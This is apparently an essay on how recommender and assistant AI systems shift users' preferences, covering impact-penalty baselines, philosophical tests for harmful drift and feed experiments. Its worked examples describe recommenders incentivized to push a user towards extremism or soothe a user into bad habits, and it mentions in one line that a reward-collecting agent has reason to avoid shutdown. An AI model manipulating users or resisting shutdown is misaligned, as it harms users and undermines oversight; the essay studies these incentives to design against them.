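Krakovna and colleagues prove that the filter prevents interference when nothing happens by chance, but chance makes the baseline harder to define. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let the vase fall if the person was going to knock it over, and leave it intact otherwise, so the baseline must be what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulation can provide this baseline by replaying the same random numbers, but they don't know how to obtain it outside a simulation.

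The same difficulty can arise with users. Suppose ten people start with an interest in extreme content of 0.2, like Irene's. Left alone, nine stay there and one slides to 0.7, so the average becomes 0.25. If the platform can't predict who will slide and uses the average as everyone's baseline, the penalty encourages the recommender to pull the one who slid back to 0.25, but also to push the other nine up to 0.25.

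### Relapse after help

As in the belt example, an AI can prevent a change in a person and later undo that prevention. In the earlier five-step example, prevention slows the rise in Irene's interest from 0.1 to 0.02 a step. Suppose the platform gives the recommender a one-time reward if her interest is below 0.3 after three steps. Her interest is then 0.26, so the recommender collects the reward while she is still 0.24 below the natural-drift baseline of 0.5.

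Two steps remain, and there is no further reward for helping. If Irene's interest goes back to rising by 0.1 a step whenever the recommender leaves her alone, its choices are these:

| After the reward, the recommender | Final interest | Final gap from natural drift | Stepwise penalty for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps helping | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Does nothing | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Pushes her up 0.14 a step | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

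Under the natural-drift baseline, the recommender does best by pushing Irene towards extremism. Her baseline has now moved to 0.7, and the push narrows the gap between her and it from 0.24 to 0.16. The recommender uses the same rate, 0.14 a step, that produced amplification when it was used from the start. The penalty discouraged that rate then because it took Irene past her natural course. She is now below that course because the recommender helped her earlier, so the same rate brings her closer to it, and a penalty meant to prevent radicalization encourages it.

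This result requires a reward that stops while the gap remains, as it would for a mental health app that is scored once, at the end of a twelve-week course. An ordinary engagement reward doesn't stop, so it produces this sort of relapse only if extremist Irene is at least nearly as engaging as moderate Irene. By the argument from engagement, she often would be.

The stepwise baseline removes the motive. After the third step, it starts from Irene's current position of 0.26, and doing nothing would bring her to 0.36. The AI therefore incurs a penalty of 0.04 if it pushes her to 0.40 instead, and no penalty if it does nothing.

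But each step of help is still penalized by 0.08, the difference between the rise of 0.1 that would have happened and the rise of 0.02 that did. Both prevention and amplification incur smaller penalties than under the natural-drift baseline, but over five steps the penalty for prevention is still 0.40, twice the 0.20 for amplification.

Rollouts could make this worse. If Irene's interest reinforces itself, so that a small difference today becomes a large one in a year, the simulated futures diverge most when the recommender steps in early. Early help would then be the most effective but also carry the highest penalty.

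### When offsetting is the right thing to do

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues no longer thought that a penalty should remove every incentive to offset. In their door example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door behind it, which undoes its own earlier action.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door after opening it. The rollout when the agent opens the door predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized then, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, doing nothing leaves it open, so the baseline includes the broken vase. The initial inaction baseline is still a closed house with an intact vase, so it rewards closing the door.

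Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), added a second example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent driving along a straight road has to accelerate to get moving. After that, the car by default keeps its speed, runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. Braking doesn't remove that penalty and would probably add another, since it departs from what the car would have done.

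In her view, whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, while saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt. The stepwise baseline can't distinguish these cases because it discourages all offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still adopts this baseline because it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly or penalize inaction.

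Krakovna proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline, which permits offsetting, and changing the task reward so that the agent doesn't benefit from bad offsetting. The agent should receive a reward in every state where the task remains done. In the vase test, it would receive a reward of 1 at each step where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt.

For Irene, the platform would give the recommender a reward r at every step that her interest is no higher than 0.3. Suppose the penalty, with weight λ, also applies at every step. Over the last two steps, the gaps from natural drift add up to 0.72 if the recommender keeps helping her and 0.36 if it pushes her interest up. Pushing therefore reduces the penalty by 0.36λ but loses 2r in rewards, so the recommender will keep helping if r is greater than 0.18λ. This prevents the relapse, but only because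 someone has decided that Irene's interest should stay at or below 0.3.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of leaving that work in place. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for preferences.

A recommender could keep Irene from rising above 0.3 by hiding everything her brother posts, including the family news, and a large enough r would make that worthwhile.

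Their second objection is that many tasks have no end point, and the agent collects its rewards along the way. Engagement works like this, because each click brings a little reward but leaves no finished state that the platform could go on rewarding. They also point out that an agent that keeps collecting rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being shut down. For a recommender, Irene deleting the app has much the same effect as a shutdown, even if leaving is best for her. This last objection adds less here, because a recommender rewarded for engagement already loses reward when users leave.

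Where such a reward isn't feasible, Vika suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. Irene's baseline would then restart at 0.26 after the third step and reach 0.46 by the fifth. Pushing her to 0.54 would create a gap of 0.08, which would remove the motive for a relapse, but further help would still bring a penalty of 0.16 by the end. The suggestion also depends on rewards being rare. If every click earned a reward, the baseline would restart almost constantly and become nearly the same as the stepwise one.

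Krakovna was not satisfied with these repairs. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she called resetting the baseline somewhat hacky, doubted that a designer could specify all the good consequences of a completed task, and said the choice of baseline was still an open question.

### Drift that the system started

The door example matters most for a drift that the AI system began. Suppose Irene's brother posts only holiday photographs, and her interest in extreme content would have stayed at 0.2. The recommender suggests a political group to her. The group's members then raise her interest by 0.1 a step with no further recommendations, and after three steps it reaches 0.5. Bringing her interest back to 0.2 would be repair, like closing the door, because the recommender started the drift.

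If the recommender lowers her interest to 0.4 in the fourth step, the gap from the initial inaction baseline falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Doing nothing would have widened it to 0.4. The stepwise baseline, however, includes the effects of the recommender's earlier influence. Under that baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty, while the repair incurs a penalty of 0.2 because her interest would otherwise have risen to 0.6.

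| What the system does | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a welcome natural change | Encourages | Penalizes | Penalizes |
| Prevents a harmful natural drift | Encourages | Penalizes | Penalizes |
| Pushes the user back after helping | Penalizes | Encourages | Penalizes |
| Repairs a drift it began | Encourages | Encourages | Penalizes |

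A designer would want to encourage prevention and repair and penalize the other two, but no baseline here does that. Blocking a welcome change and preventing a harmful one are treated the same in every column because both are interference. To distinguish them, the designer would have to judge what is good for the user, and to distinguish repair from prevention, the designer would have to know what caused the drift.

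In principle, the initial inaction baseline provides that knowledge. If Irene's interest is 0.9 and would have been 0.7 without the recommender, then the recommender caused 0.2 of it. The penalty encourages the recommender to bring her back to 0.7 and discourages it from going further and offsetting her natural drift.

The recommender's share can be estimated only as reliably as natural drift. If the platform estimates natural drift from users who were already following an earlier recommender's suggestions, it may put Irene's natural interest at 0.9 and find nothing to repair. Her brother may also have found his extremist posts through the same recommender. In that case, if "no AI" means only that the recommender leaves Irene alone, his influence on her counts as natural. If it means that nobody ever had the recommender, some of his influence is due to the recommender, and reducing it would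 be repair. Krakovna and colleagues mention both definitions of inaction, an agent that takes no action and an agent that nobody ever switched on, and use the first in their experiments.

Lindner and colleagues propose drawing a causal graph of the agent and its environment. When the task is to reach a goal state, anything that state causes is a consequence of the task, and the agent should not undo it. The agent may undo its other effects. This would let an agent close the door without breaking the rescued vase, but they have no version of the method for tasks that earn reward continuously. The graph would also have to include the people around Irene and how they influence one another.

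The comparison also gets harder over time. Krakovna said on AXRP that a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start becomes less and less like the actual world, and less relevant to it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing a recent change is often welcome, but reversing an old one can do serious harm because people have since made decisions that depend on it. Suppose a recommender got Irene interested in cycling ten years ago, and she met her husband and most of her friends through a cycling club. Because the recommender caused this departure from her natural drift, a penalty measured from the start would still encourage the recommender to steer her away from cycling.

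## Which drifts count as harmful

To slow Irene's slide into extremism without interfering with her new interest in gardening, a recommender's designer needs a test that tells the two apart. The obvious test counts a drift as harmful if the user would regret it. This works for the smoker who wishes he had never started. It also seems to spare the designer from judging anyone's tastes or opinions, since the user judges the drift instead.

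### A drift the user would regret

If the designer relies on Irene's own judgment of her slide into extremism, the verdict depends on whether she stays in the movement. If she stays, she will probably be glad that she gave up her old views. If she later leaves, she may regret having joined. But a believer who loses his faith may also regret his years in the church, and few people would conclude that his conversion was harmful from the start. To count Irene's slide as harmful, the designer needs some reason other than regret to trust the judgment she would make after leaving over the one she would make if she stayed.

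People can also regret the results of a preference without regretting the preference. A smoker can regret his cough but not his wish for the next cigarette. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man called Proximus, who cares less about a pain the further off it is, and so often chooses a much worse pain later over a mild one soon. Parfit argues that even when the worse pain arrives, Proximus never regrets having this bias now, or having had it in the recent past. At most he regrets having had it long ago.

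Parfit mentions a view on which the smoker's wish to smoke deserves less weight, or none, if he regrets having it. On that view, anyone helping him has a reason to side with his desire to stop. The view doesn't help with Irene's case, because she has no such regret after her slide.

### Four tests and four drifts

Regret is easy to confuse with three other grounds for calling a drift harmful. The person may object to the drift before it happens. It may conflict with her higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Or she might reject it if she knew the facts and had thought them through, even if she never actually does. The table gives likely verdicts for typical cases.

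| Drift | Earlier self objects | Later self regrets it | Higher-order preferences reject it | Informed, reflective self rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction to cigarettes | Usually | Often | Yes, unless the smoker is content to be one | Probably |
| Irene's radicalization | Yes | Not while she remains an extremist | Yes before the slide, no after it | Probably, if it rests on false claims |
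| Religious conversion | Often | Rarely while the faith lasts | Sometimes before, rarely after | Depends on whether the religion is true |
| A slowly acquired taste for free jazz | Sometimes | No | No | No |

Addiction is a convenient example of harmful drift because it usually fails every test. The other three drifts are harder to classify, and a designer who generalized from smoking would misjudge them.

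### The earlier self

Irene at the start would be horrified to learn that she will be an extremist in a year. A teenager who can't stand free jazz may also dislike the thought of listening to it every evening at forty, but that objection depends on her present taste and would disappear if she came to enjoy the music. Irene doesn't want to be an extremist even if she would enjoy it, and the prospect of enjoying it may make things worse. If only objections like Irene's make a drift harmful, coming to love jazz doesn't count, but religious conversion still might, since a committed atheist may object just as firmly to becoming a believer.

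The timing of an objection also matters. Parfit considers the view that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, combined with the requirement to treat all times in her life alike. Together they imply that she should try to fulfil some desires she no longer has and will never have again. He finds this implausible. If he is right, the wishes Irene had as a moderate count for much less once she has permanently become an extremist. Before the slide, they are still her present wishes and count in full. The case for preventing a drift that hasn't begun would then be stronger than the case for reversing one that is complete. However, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we have stopped caring about.

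Future desires support the opposite conclusion. If what Irene will want next year gives her reasons today, then the extremist she is about to become has a claim too. Parfit thought that future reasons do have authority in the present, and that this is a problem for subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons come from her desires. Shemmer argues in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit is only partly right, because future reasons only sometimes have this authority. It is also doubtful that the extremist's claim counts against prevention, because if the recommender stops the slide, her desires will never exist and nobody will be left with frustrated desires.

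L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem for the earlier self. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent or converting to a religion, change what a person values, and she can't know beforehand what the change will be like. An atheist who objects to becoming a believer therefore objects to something he can't yet imagine. Carroll and colleagues summarize Paul as concluding that decisions that change the self have no rational basis. This would undermine Irene's objection to a drift that hasn't begun, but it would equally undermine any argument for letting the drift happen.

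Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), replies that a person can still estimate how likely she is to value the new life, for instance from what has happened to others. Irene can look at her brother and at people who have left movements like his. Paul worries that someone who relies on other people's outcomes is not choosing authentically, from her own point of view. That worry has less force here because, on her natural course, Irene will become an extremist through hundreds of small clicks without ever choosing to be one, so there is no authentic choice to protect.

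### The later self

One might trust Irene's later self because she has lived through the change. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge, a small push towards some choice, is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have produced that judgment, and proposed asking for agreement both before and after. Irene's slide passes Paul and Sunstein's test because she judges herself better off afterwards, but it fails Pettigrew's because she would not have agreed to it beforehand. His objection applies even though nobody designed the slide, because the slide also shapes her later judgment.

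Parents often tell a child that she will later be glad she took piano lessons. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined arguments of this type in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). Such an argument would support Irene's slide into extremism, because as an extremist she would be glad of it, but it would equally support staying moderate, because as a moderate she would be glad of that. Her predicted approval therefore gives no reason to prefer either course.

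Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) offers a reason to discount some later approval. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If only satisfying wants counts, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster asks why satisfying wants should decide what is just when a process that pre-empts the choice may have shaped those wants. Philosophers call preferences that adjust in this way adaptive.

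Suppose Irene's moderate friends stop calling as her preferences drift, and she decides they were never worth knowing. Her lack of regret would then be a result of losing them. Before a drift starts, a designer who expects Irene to end up content should therefore ask why she will be. If she will be content because she has lost the alternatives, her contentment is no reason to let the drift go ahead.

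Some philosophers defend adaptive preferences, and it would go too far to be suspicious of all of them. A runner who ruins her knee, takes up swimming and comes to love it has adapted to what is available, and she is better off for it. Elster separates adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from deliberate efforts to shape one's own desires, but the swimmer may never have tried to change what she wanted. Acquired tastes are often not deliberate either, as when someone comes to love free jazz only because her husband plays nothing else.

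### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to take it. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) explains that such an addict is unwilling because he wants the desire not to take it to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this kind of preference a second-order volition. According to course notes from Pomona College, the unwilling addict's will is not free "because it is not the will that he ..."

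Unlike regret, this test can identify a harmful preference while the person is still acting on it, before he recovers and looks back. It also distinguishes the smoker from the jazz lover. Both do something every evening that they once disliked, but only the smoker wishes he didn't want to do it.

Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is happy with his desire for the drug, and a "wanton" addict, who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The test does not count either addiction as harmful, even if the drug is killing both men.

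Irene's higher-order preferences change along with the rest of her. At the start she would hate to become someone who wants extremist posts, but afterwards she may be proud of wanting them and ashamed of her former indifference. In that case, Frankfurt's test gives opposite answers before and after the drift, and the designer still has to decide which one to rely on. Kanwal and Tran build higher-order preferences into their framework, but they concede that the ones they chose are "not uniquely correct" and reflect normative choices.

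### A better-informed self

The last test works best for contented extremists. If Irene is hostile to some group because of invented crime figures, she would presumably not be hostile if she knew the real ones. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues leaned towards treating this kind of shift as a change in her beliefs about the world rather than in her preferences. They suggested that a designer could score outcomes by how the person would judge them with correct beliefs.

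Extremism can also come from values. Even with perfect information, Irene might put her own nation's interests above everything else. In the case of conversion, a designer would have to decide whether the religion is true before saying what an informed person would think of it. The idealization may also reach a different result if the designer starts from the extremist Irene instead of the moderate one.

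Nobody can consult the idealized self either, since no real person will ever become one. Carroll and colleagues discuss two versions. In Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952), the standard is how an omniscient observer would judge things. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), it is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". The alternative is to infer what people truly want from their biased choices, but this requires an accurate model of the biases, and earlier work had shown that learning such a model is impossible in general.

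*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls it a failure of alignment when an AI system earns reward for acting against a user's true preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true set of preferences.

Still, the idea of an informed self helps explain why some drifts are welcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports people whose moral choices shifted gradually, and suggests that some of them may have been constructing their preferences as they went. If so, an AI system should follow their later choices, because these are better formed than their first ones. The jazz lover may be in the same position, since she knows more about what the music offers after fifty records than she did after one. But the platform may be unable to distinguish a user who is finding out what she thinks from one whose preferences are drifting harmfully, because it records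 only their changing clicks.

### Preferences as changing reward functions

The four tests disagree because each gives authority to a different version of the person. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this disagreement. The standard model behind reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, so it covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The transition rule is

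T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so the AI's action aₜ can change both.

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist, is in such a situation. His original self scores each step at 10 if the recommender does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. His converted self scores the same steps at −100 and 100. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30 for the original Bob and −300 for the converted one, while showing him conspiracy theories at every step totals −300 and 300. Each self wants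 the recommender to follow his preferences even when Bob is in the other state, so no policy is optimal for both.

The example of Alice is less extreme. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that learned to maximize her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, which would leave her eating badly and feeling fine about it.

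Alice's case also shows why a regret test is dangerous as a training objective. The assistant can avoid her regret by keeping her healthy, or by making sure she doesn't mind being unhealthy. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that scores every action by the preferences the person has at the end, on the grounds that people often judge best in hindsight. They call it "carte blanche" for influence. Under this objective, a recommender should convert Bob even if it has only one step to do so.

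But a person's original preferences are not always the safer standard. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he knows it wouldn't make him happy. Without encouragement, he never tries. If his AI assistant motivates him to become a poet, he finds that he hates it and scores every further step as a poet at −10. An assistant that serves his original preferences will motivate him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he hates it.

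### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energize her, or do nothing. When she is tired, Diana doesn't want nudges, but when she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same mathematics as Bob's, with tired Diana having the original Bob's scores and energized Diana having the converted Bob's.

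Many people would say that the recommender should leave Bob alone and that the trainer should get Diana off the couch. If both judgments are right, no general rule based only on the mathematics can produce both, because it must treat Bob and Diana alike. The table shows what the AI system would do under six of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, if Bob starts as his original self, Diana starts tired and Derek starts ambitious.

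| Preferences that score the AI's actions | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at each moment | Converts him | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| Those at the end | Converts him | Nudges her | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Those at the start | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Those under natural drift | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
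| Those at each moment, if natural drift stays unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| Those at the next step only | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |

Bob and Diana are treated the same in every row. The seventh objective uses the one set of preferences that the designer picks as correct, so the designer could pick differently for Bob and for Diana, but only by knowing their stories. The eighth permits influence only when every version of the person prefers the result to inaction, and it leaves all three alone.

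Carroll and colleagues admit that their argument depends partly on the model being incomplete. A fuller description would record that conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy, which could distinguish the two cases mathematically. They answer that designers will rarely elicit everything that matters, especially as numerical rewards, so real systems could well learn similar numbers for situations that people judge in opposite ways. They also assume that the nudge in Diana's case is right only for the sake of argument, and say elsewhere that it is hard to assess, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace. This doubt doesn't defeat their argument, which needs only one pair of cases with matching numbers and different right answers.

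The same applies to natural drift. Even if a designer recorded Irene's approval at each stage along with her interest, the numbers for extremism and gardening might still match, since she may approve of both equally.

### Judging by the preferences of natural drift

Under the objective that uses preferences under natural drift, the recommender maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no AI influence) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

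At each step, every cognitive state that the person might naturally have reached contributes its score, weighted by its probability.

Suppose Irene would score an extremist post at 1 if she were an extremist and at −1 if she were a moderate. If p is the probability that she would have become an extremist by now, the post is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With p at 0.9, a recommender gains 0.8 by showing it to her, even if she is still a moderate. With p at 0.3, it loses 0.4, even if she is one of the people who would have become extremists. So whether the objective encourages the recommender to show her extremist posts depends on how likely she was to become an extremist, not on how harmful that change would be.

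Carroll and colleagues also show that this objective can lead an assistant to push people off their natural course. Left alone, Derek would have kept his ambition to become a poet without acting on it. The objective therefore scores every step by the preferences he has while he holds that ambition, and the assistant scores highest by pushing him to become a poet, a life he will hate.

Clickbait causes a similar failure. In the paper's example, the user would naturally see ordinary news and keep trusting the feed, and a trusting user finds clickbait more appealing. The recommender shows her clickbait at every step because it would please this hypothetical user, although the actual user became disillusioned after the first one. Nothing was wrong with the natural drift, but natural preferences are a poor guide here because they belong to someone who hasn't experienced what the AI system did.

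### Weighing one self against another

No single version of the person is a reliable judge, so one might combine the judgments of several. Pettigrew proposes that someone facing a change in values should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values and choose by a weighted average of their evaluations. He is thinking of decisions like whether to have a child, but notes that values also change through forces beyond our control, as when people's politics shift with age.

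If a drift has not yet begun, the result depends on how much weight each self gets. Suppose a moderate Irene rates a moderate life at 8 and an extremist life at −6, while an extremist Irene would rate the extremist life at 10. If she stays moderate, all her selves are moderate and the average is 8. If she becomes an extremist and her earlier self has weight w, the average is −6w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 16w. Becoming an extremist is therefore worse than staying moderate if w is more than one eighth.

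That answer seems reasonable, but it would change if Irene were more fanatical. If she rated her extremist life at 30, the slide would average 12 with equal weights and count as good for her, so the case for allowing the slide would be stronger if the movement won her over more completely.

The fanatic may be exaggerating, and her 30 may not be on the same scale as the moderate's 8. Carroll and colleagues explain why this is hard to correct. The original Bob could prevent his conversion by strengthening his objection from −100 to −1,000, because the recommender would then need many more steps to make up the loss. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own score, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. Without a common scale, the designer can't tell whether an extreme score reflects strong feeling or strategic voting.

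Paul has said she does not find Pettigrew's theory convincing. Carroll and colleagues think it makes significant progress, but they point out that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make plans she later abandons. They also question whether the weights can be separated from the evaluations. When a moderate Irene rates an extremist life at −6, she may already have accounted for the fact that she would be happy living it. Giving her extremist self a separate weight would then count that happiness twice.

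## Whether harmful drift can be predicted and slowed

Even if a designer has decided that Irene's slide into extremism is harmful, a recommender can prevent it only if the platform can predict how her preferences will change and has some way to influence that change. The drift penalty also depends on being able to make this prediction.

### Natural drift in real users

Nobody can observe the same person both with a recommender and without one. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. If we simply count clicks, we attribute her visit to the hat's page to the recommender, although she might have searched for a hat anyway. In Irene's case, the platform would have to know what she would have wanted after a year without the recommender, not just which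 page she would have visited next.

Researchers can avoid this problem for groups by assigning users to two feeds at random. Given the same feed, the two groups would have drifted alike on average, so a later difference between them must come from the feeds. But a group shows natural drift only if no recommender has influenced it, and recommenders have usually been influencing everyone for years before an experiment starts.

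*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Active American users were randomly assigned to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small compared with how widely people differ from one another. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these views, partly because it had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following once it was off.

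A platform that moved Irene to a chronological feed today would therefore mistake some of the algorithm's past influence for natural drift.

The users who stayed on the chronological feed throughout are a better guide to natural drift. But only 24 per cent of participants used that feed before the experiment, and people who opt out of the default may differ from everyone else. Some of them may also have used the algorithmic feed since Twitter introduced it in 2016.

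A random feed isn't neutral either. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalized feed of two million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok with randomly chosen posts, and compared them with six million users who kept their personalized feed. She counted "toxic" posts, meaning those that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Among the users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment, those with the personalized feed saw 38 in a month, and those with the random feed saw 49 per cent fewer. Among the users who had seen the fewest, the random feed raised the number from 10 to 13.

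Early in her drift, Irene would probably resemble the second group. If so, a random recommender, which Carroll and colleagues used as a stand-in for no influence, would show her more extremist posts than a personalized one. It would also change how much she used the platform. Overall usage fell by 35 per cent with the random feed, and the users who had seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms.

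*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that in experiments on news feeds, what happens to one user also depends on which feed other users have. Turning off the recommender for Irene alone would not stop it from influencing her brother.

Researchers have also used automated accounts to try to separate a recommender's influence from users' own choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had four bots watch the same 60 videos from the viewing history of each of 125 real users. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, for instance by always choosing the first video in the sidebar. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied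 the user, and the gap was widest for the most partisan users.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't pushing unwilling viewers to the far right, at least after the platform changed it in 2019. But it doesn't reveal natural drift. That would require observing users without the recommender, whereas the bots keep the recommender and remove the user's choices. The histories that the bots copied don't provide this baseline either, because the real users were seeing YouTube's recommendations when they built them up. The bots also have no preferences, so they can record what a recommender offers but not how a person changes after watching it.

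Experiments can therefore compare how groups drift under different feeds, but a drift penalty needs Irene's own course.

### How a drift feeds on itself

If preferences drifted at a steady rate, as in the examples where Irene's interest rises by 0.1 a step, a platform could predict them by extrapolation. Models of recommendation suggest that drift is often less regular, because a small interest leads to more exposure, which strengthens the interest.

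Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a simple version of this loop. The recommender assigns each item a score s for how well it fits what the system has learned about the user, and converts the score into a predicted probability that she will like the item, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The user's actual probability differs from the prediction because exposure shifts her taste. For a positive score, it is

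σ(s) + γ · (1 − σ(s)) · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily this user is influenced. The function r is small when she has hardly any leaning, peaks when she has a moderate one, and falls once her opinion is firm.

With γ at 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62 per cent chance that Irene will like an extremist post with a score of 0.5, but she likes it 79 per cent of the time. The recommender therefore raises the score. At a score of 1, it predicts 73 per cent and the true figure is 85 per cent, so it raises the score again. At a score of 2, it predicts 88 per cent and the true figure is 89 per cent. The gap has almost closed, but only because Irene now likes nearly nine in ten of the extremist posts she sees.

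Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, where the user has no leanings, and that it is unstable. Any initial leaning grows at every step. The proof requires each item to have some chance of being shown, but the recommender doesn't have to favour items the user likes, so in this model leanings grow even when the feed is almost random.

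The model assumes that exposure strengthens a leaning, so it can't show that this happens. The loop as a whole has some experimental support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalization and rewards for engagement together increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. But Kalra found that most of her users' behaviour reflected fixed tastes. In the model she fitted to her data, a 1 per cent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduced sharing of them by only 0.16 per cent.

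If drift does feed on itself, it is hard to predict early, because users whose preferences will end up far apart behave alike at first. Suppose Irene has a γ of 0.5 and another user has a γ of 0.1, and the recommender gives both the same score of 0.5 for extremist posts. After 20 such posts, Irene will have liked about 16 and the other user about 13, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. By the time their records clearly differ, much of Irene's drift will already have happened.

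### Finding one user in a thousand

Even an accurate detector performs badly when its target is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is heading for extremism. The platform's detector flags 90 per cent of those users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95 per cent of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are heading for extremism, and a detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. Of its 5,085 flags, only 90, or less than 2 per cent, are correct.

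Raising the sensitivity barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 would still be right about only 2 per cent of the people it flagged. For half of the flags to be right, a detector could wrongly flag only about 90 of the other 99,900 people, which requires a specificity of more than 99.9 per cent.

The platform could run a second check on the people it has flagged. If that check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 250 of the 4,995 wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes would probably be related, because someone who reads extremist posts to write a book about them or to argue with her brother will look suspicious both times.

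Hosseinmardi and colleagues sorted 24,871 YouTube viewing histories by the kind of news in them, and 1.12 per cent fell into the group that consisted mostly of far-right content. Suppose a platform flagged every user with a history like that. If one user in 1,000 were heading for extremism, and all of those users had such a history, about 9 per cent of the flags would be right. That is better than 2 per cent, because this rule would wrongly flag about 1 per cent of other users instead of 5 per cent. But it would flag Irene only after she had started watching mostly far-right content, when there would be much less to prevent.

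What someone watches now is also a poor guide to how her preferences will change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite earlier studies that followed real YouTube users for months and found that, on average, the users didn't watch more radical content over time. Many people in the far-right group may therefore have settled tastes. A recommender that tried to change those tastes would be reversing a preference rather than slowing drift.

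Problem gambling should be easier to predict than extremism. A betting site records every deposit, stake and loss, so it can observe much of the harm directly, while a social platform has to infer a user's opinions from their clicks. Some gamblers also ask a site to ban them, which gives a detector examples to learn from. A detector for extremism has no similar examples, because people who are content with their extreme views don't report themselves.

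Problem gambling is also likely to be more common among a betting site's customers than extremism is among a social platform's users. If one customer in 50 were developing a problem, the same detector would flag 1,800 of 100,000 customers correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so 27 per cent of its flags would be correct. If one in 20 were, the share would be 49 per cent. The site might then reasonably remind every flagged customer how much they have lost, since a reminder would barely inconvenience a contented gambler. A social platform with only 2 per cent of its flags correct would have a much weaker case for trying to change the politics of the people it flagged.

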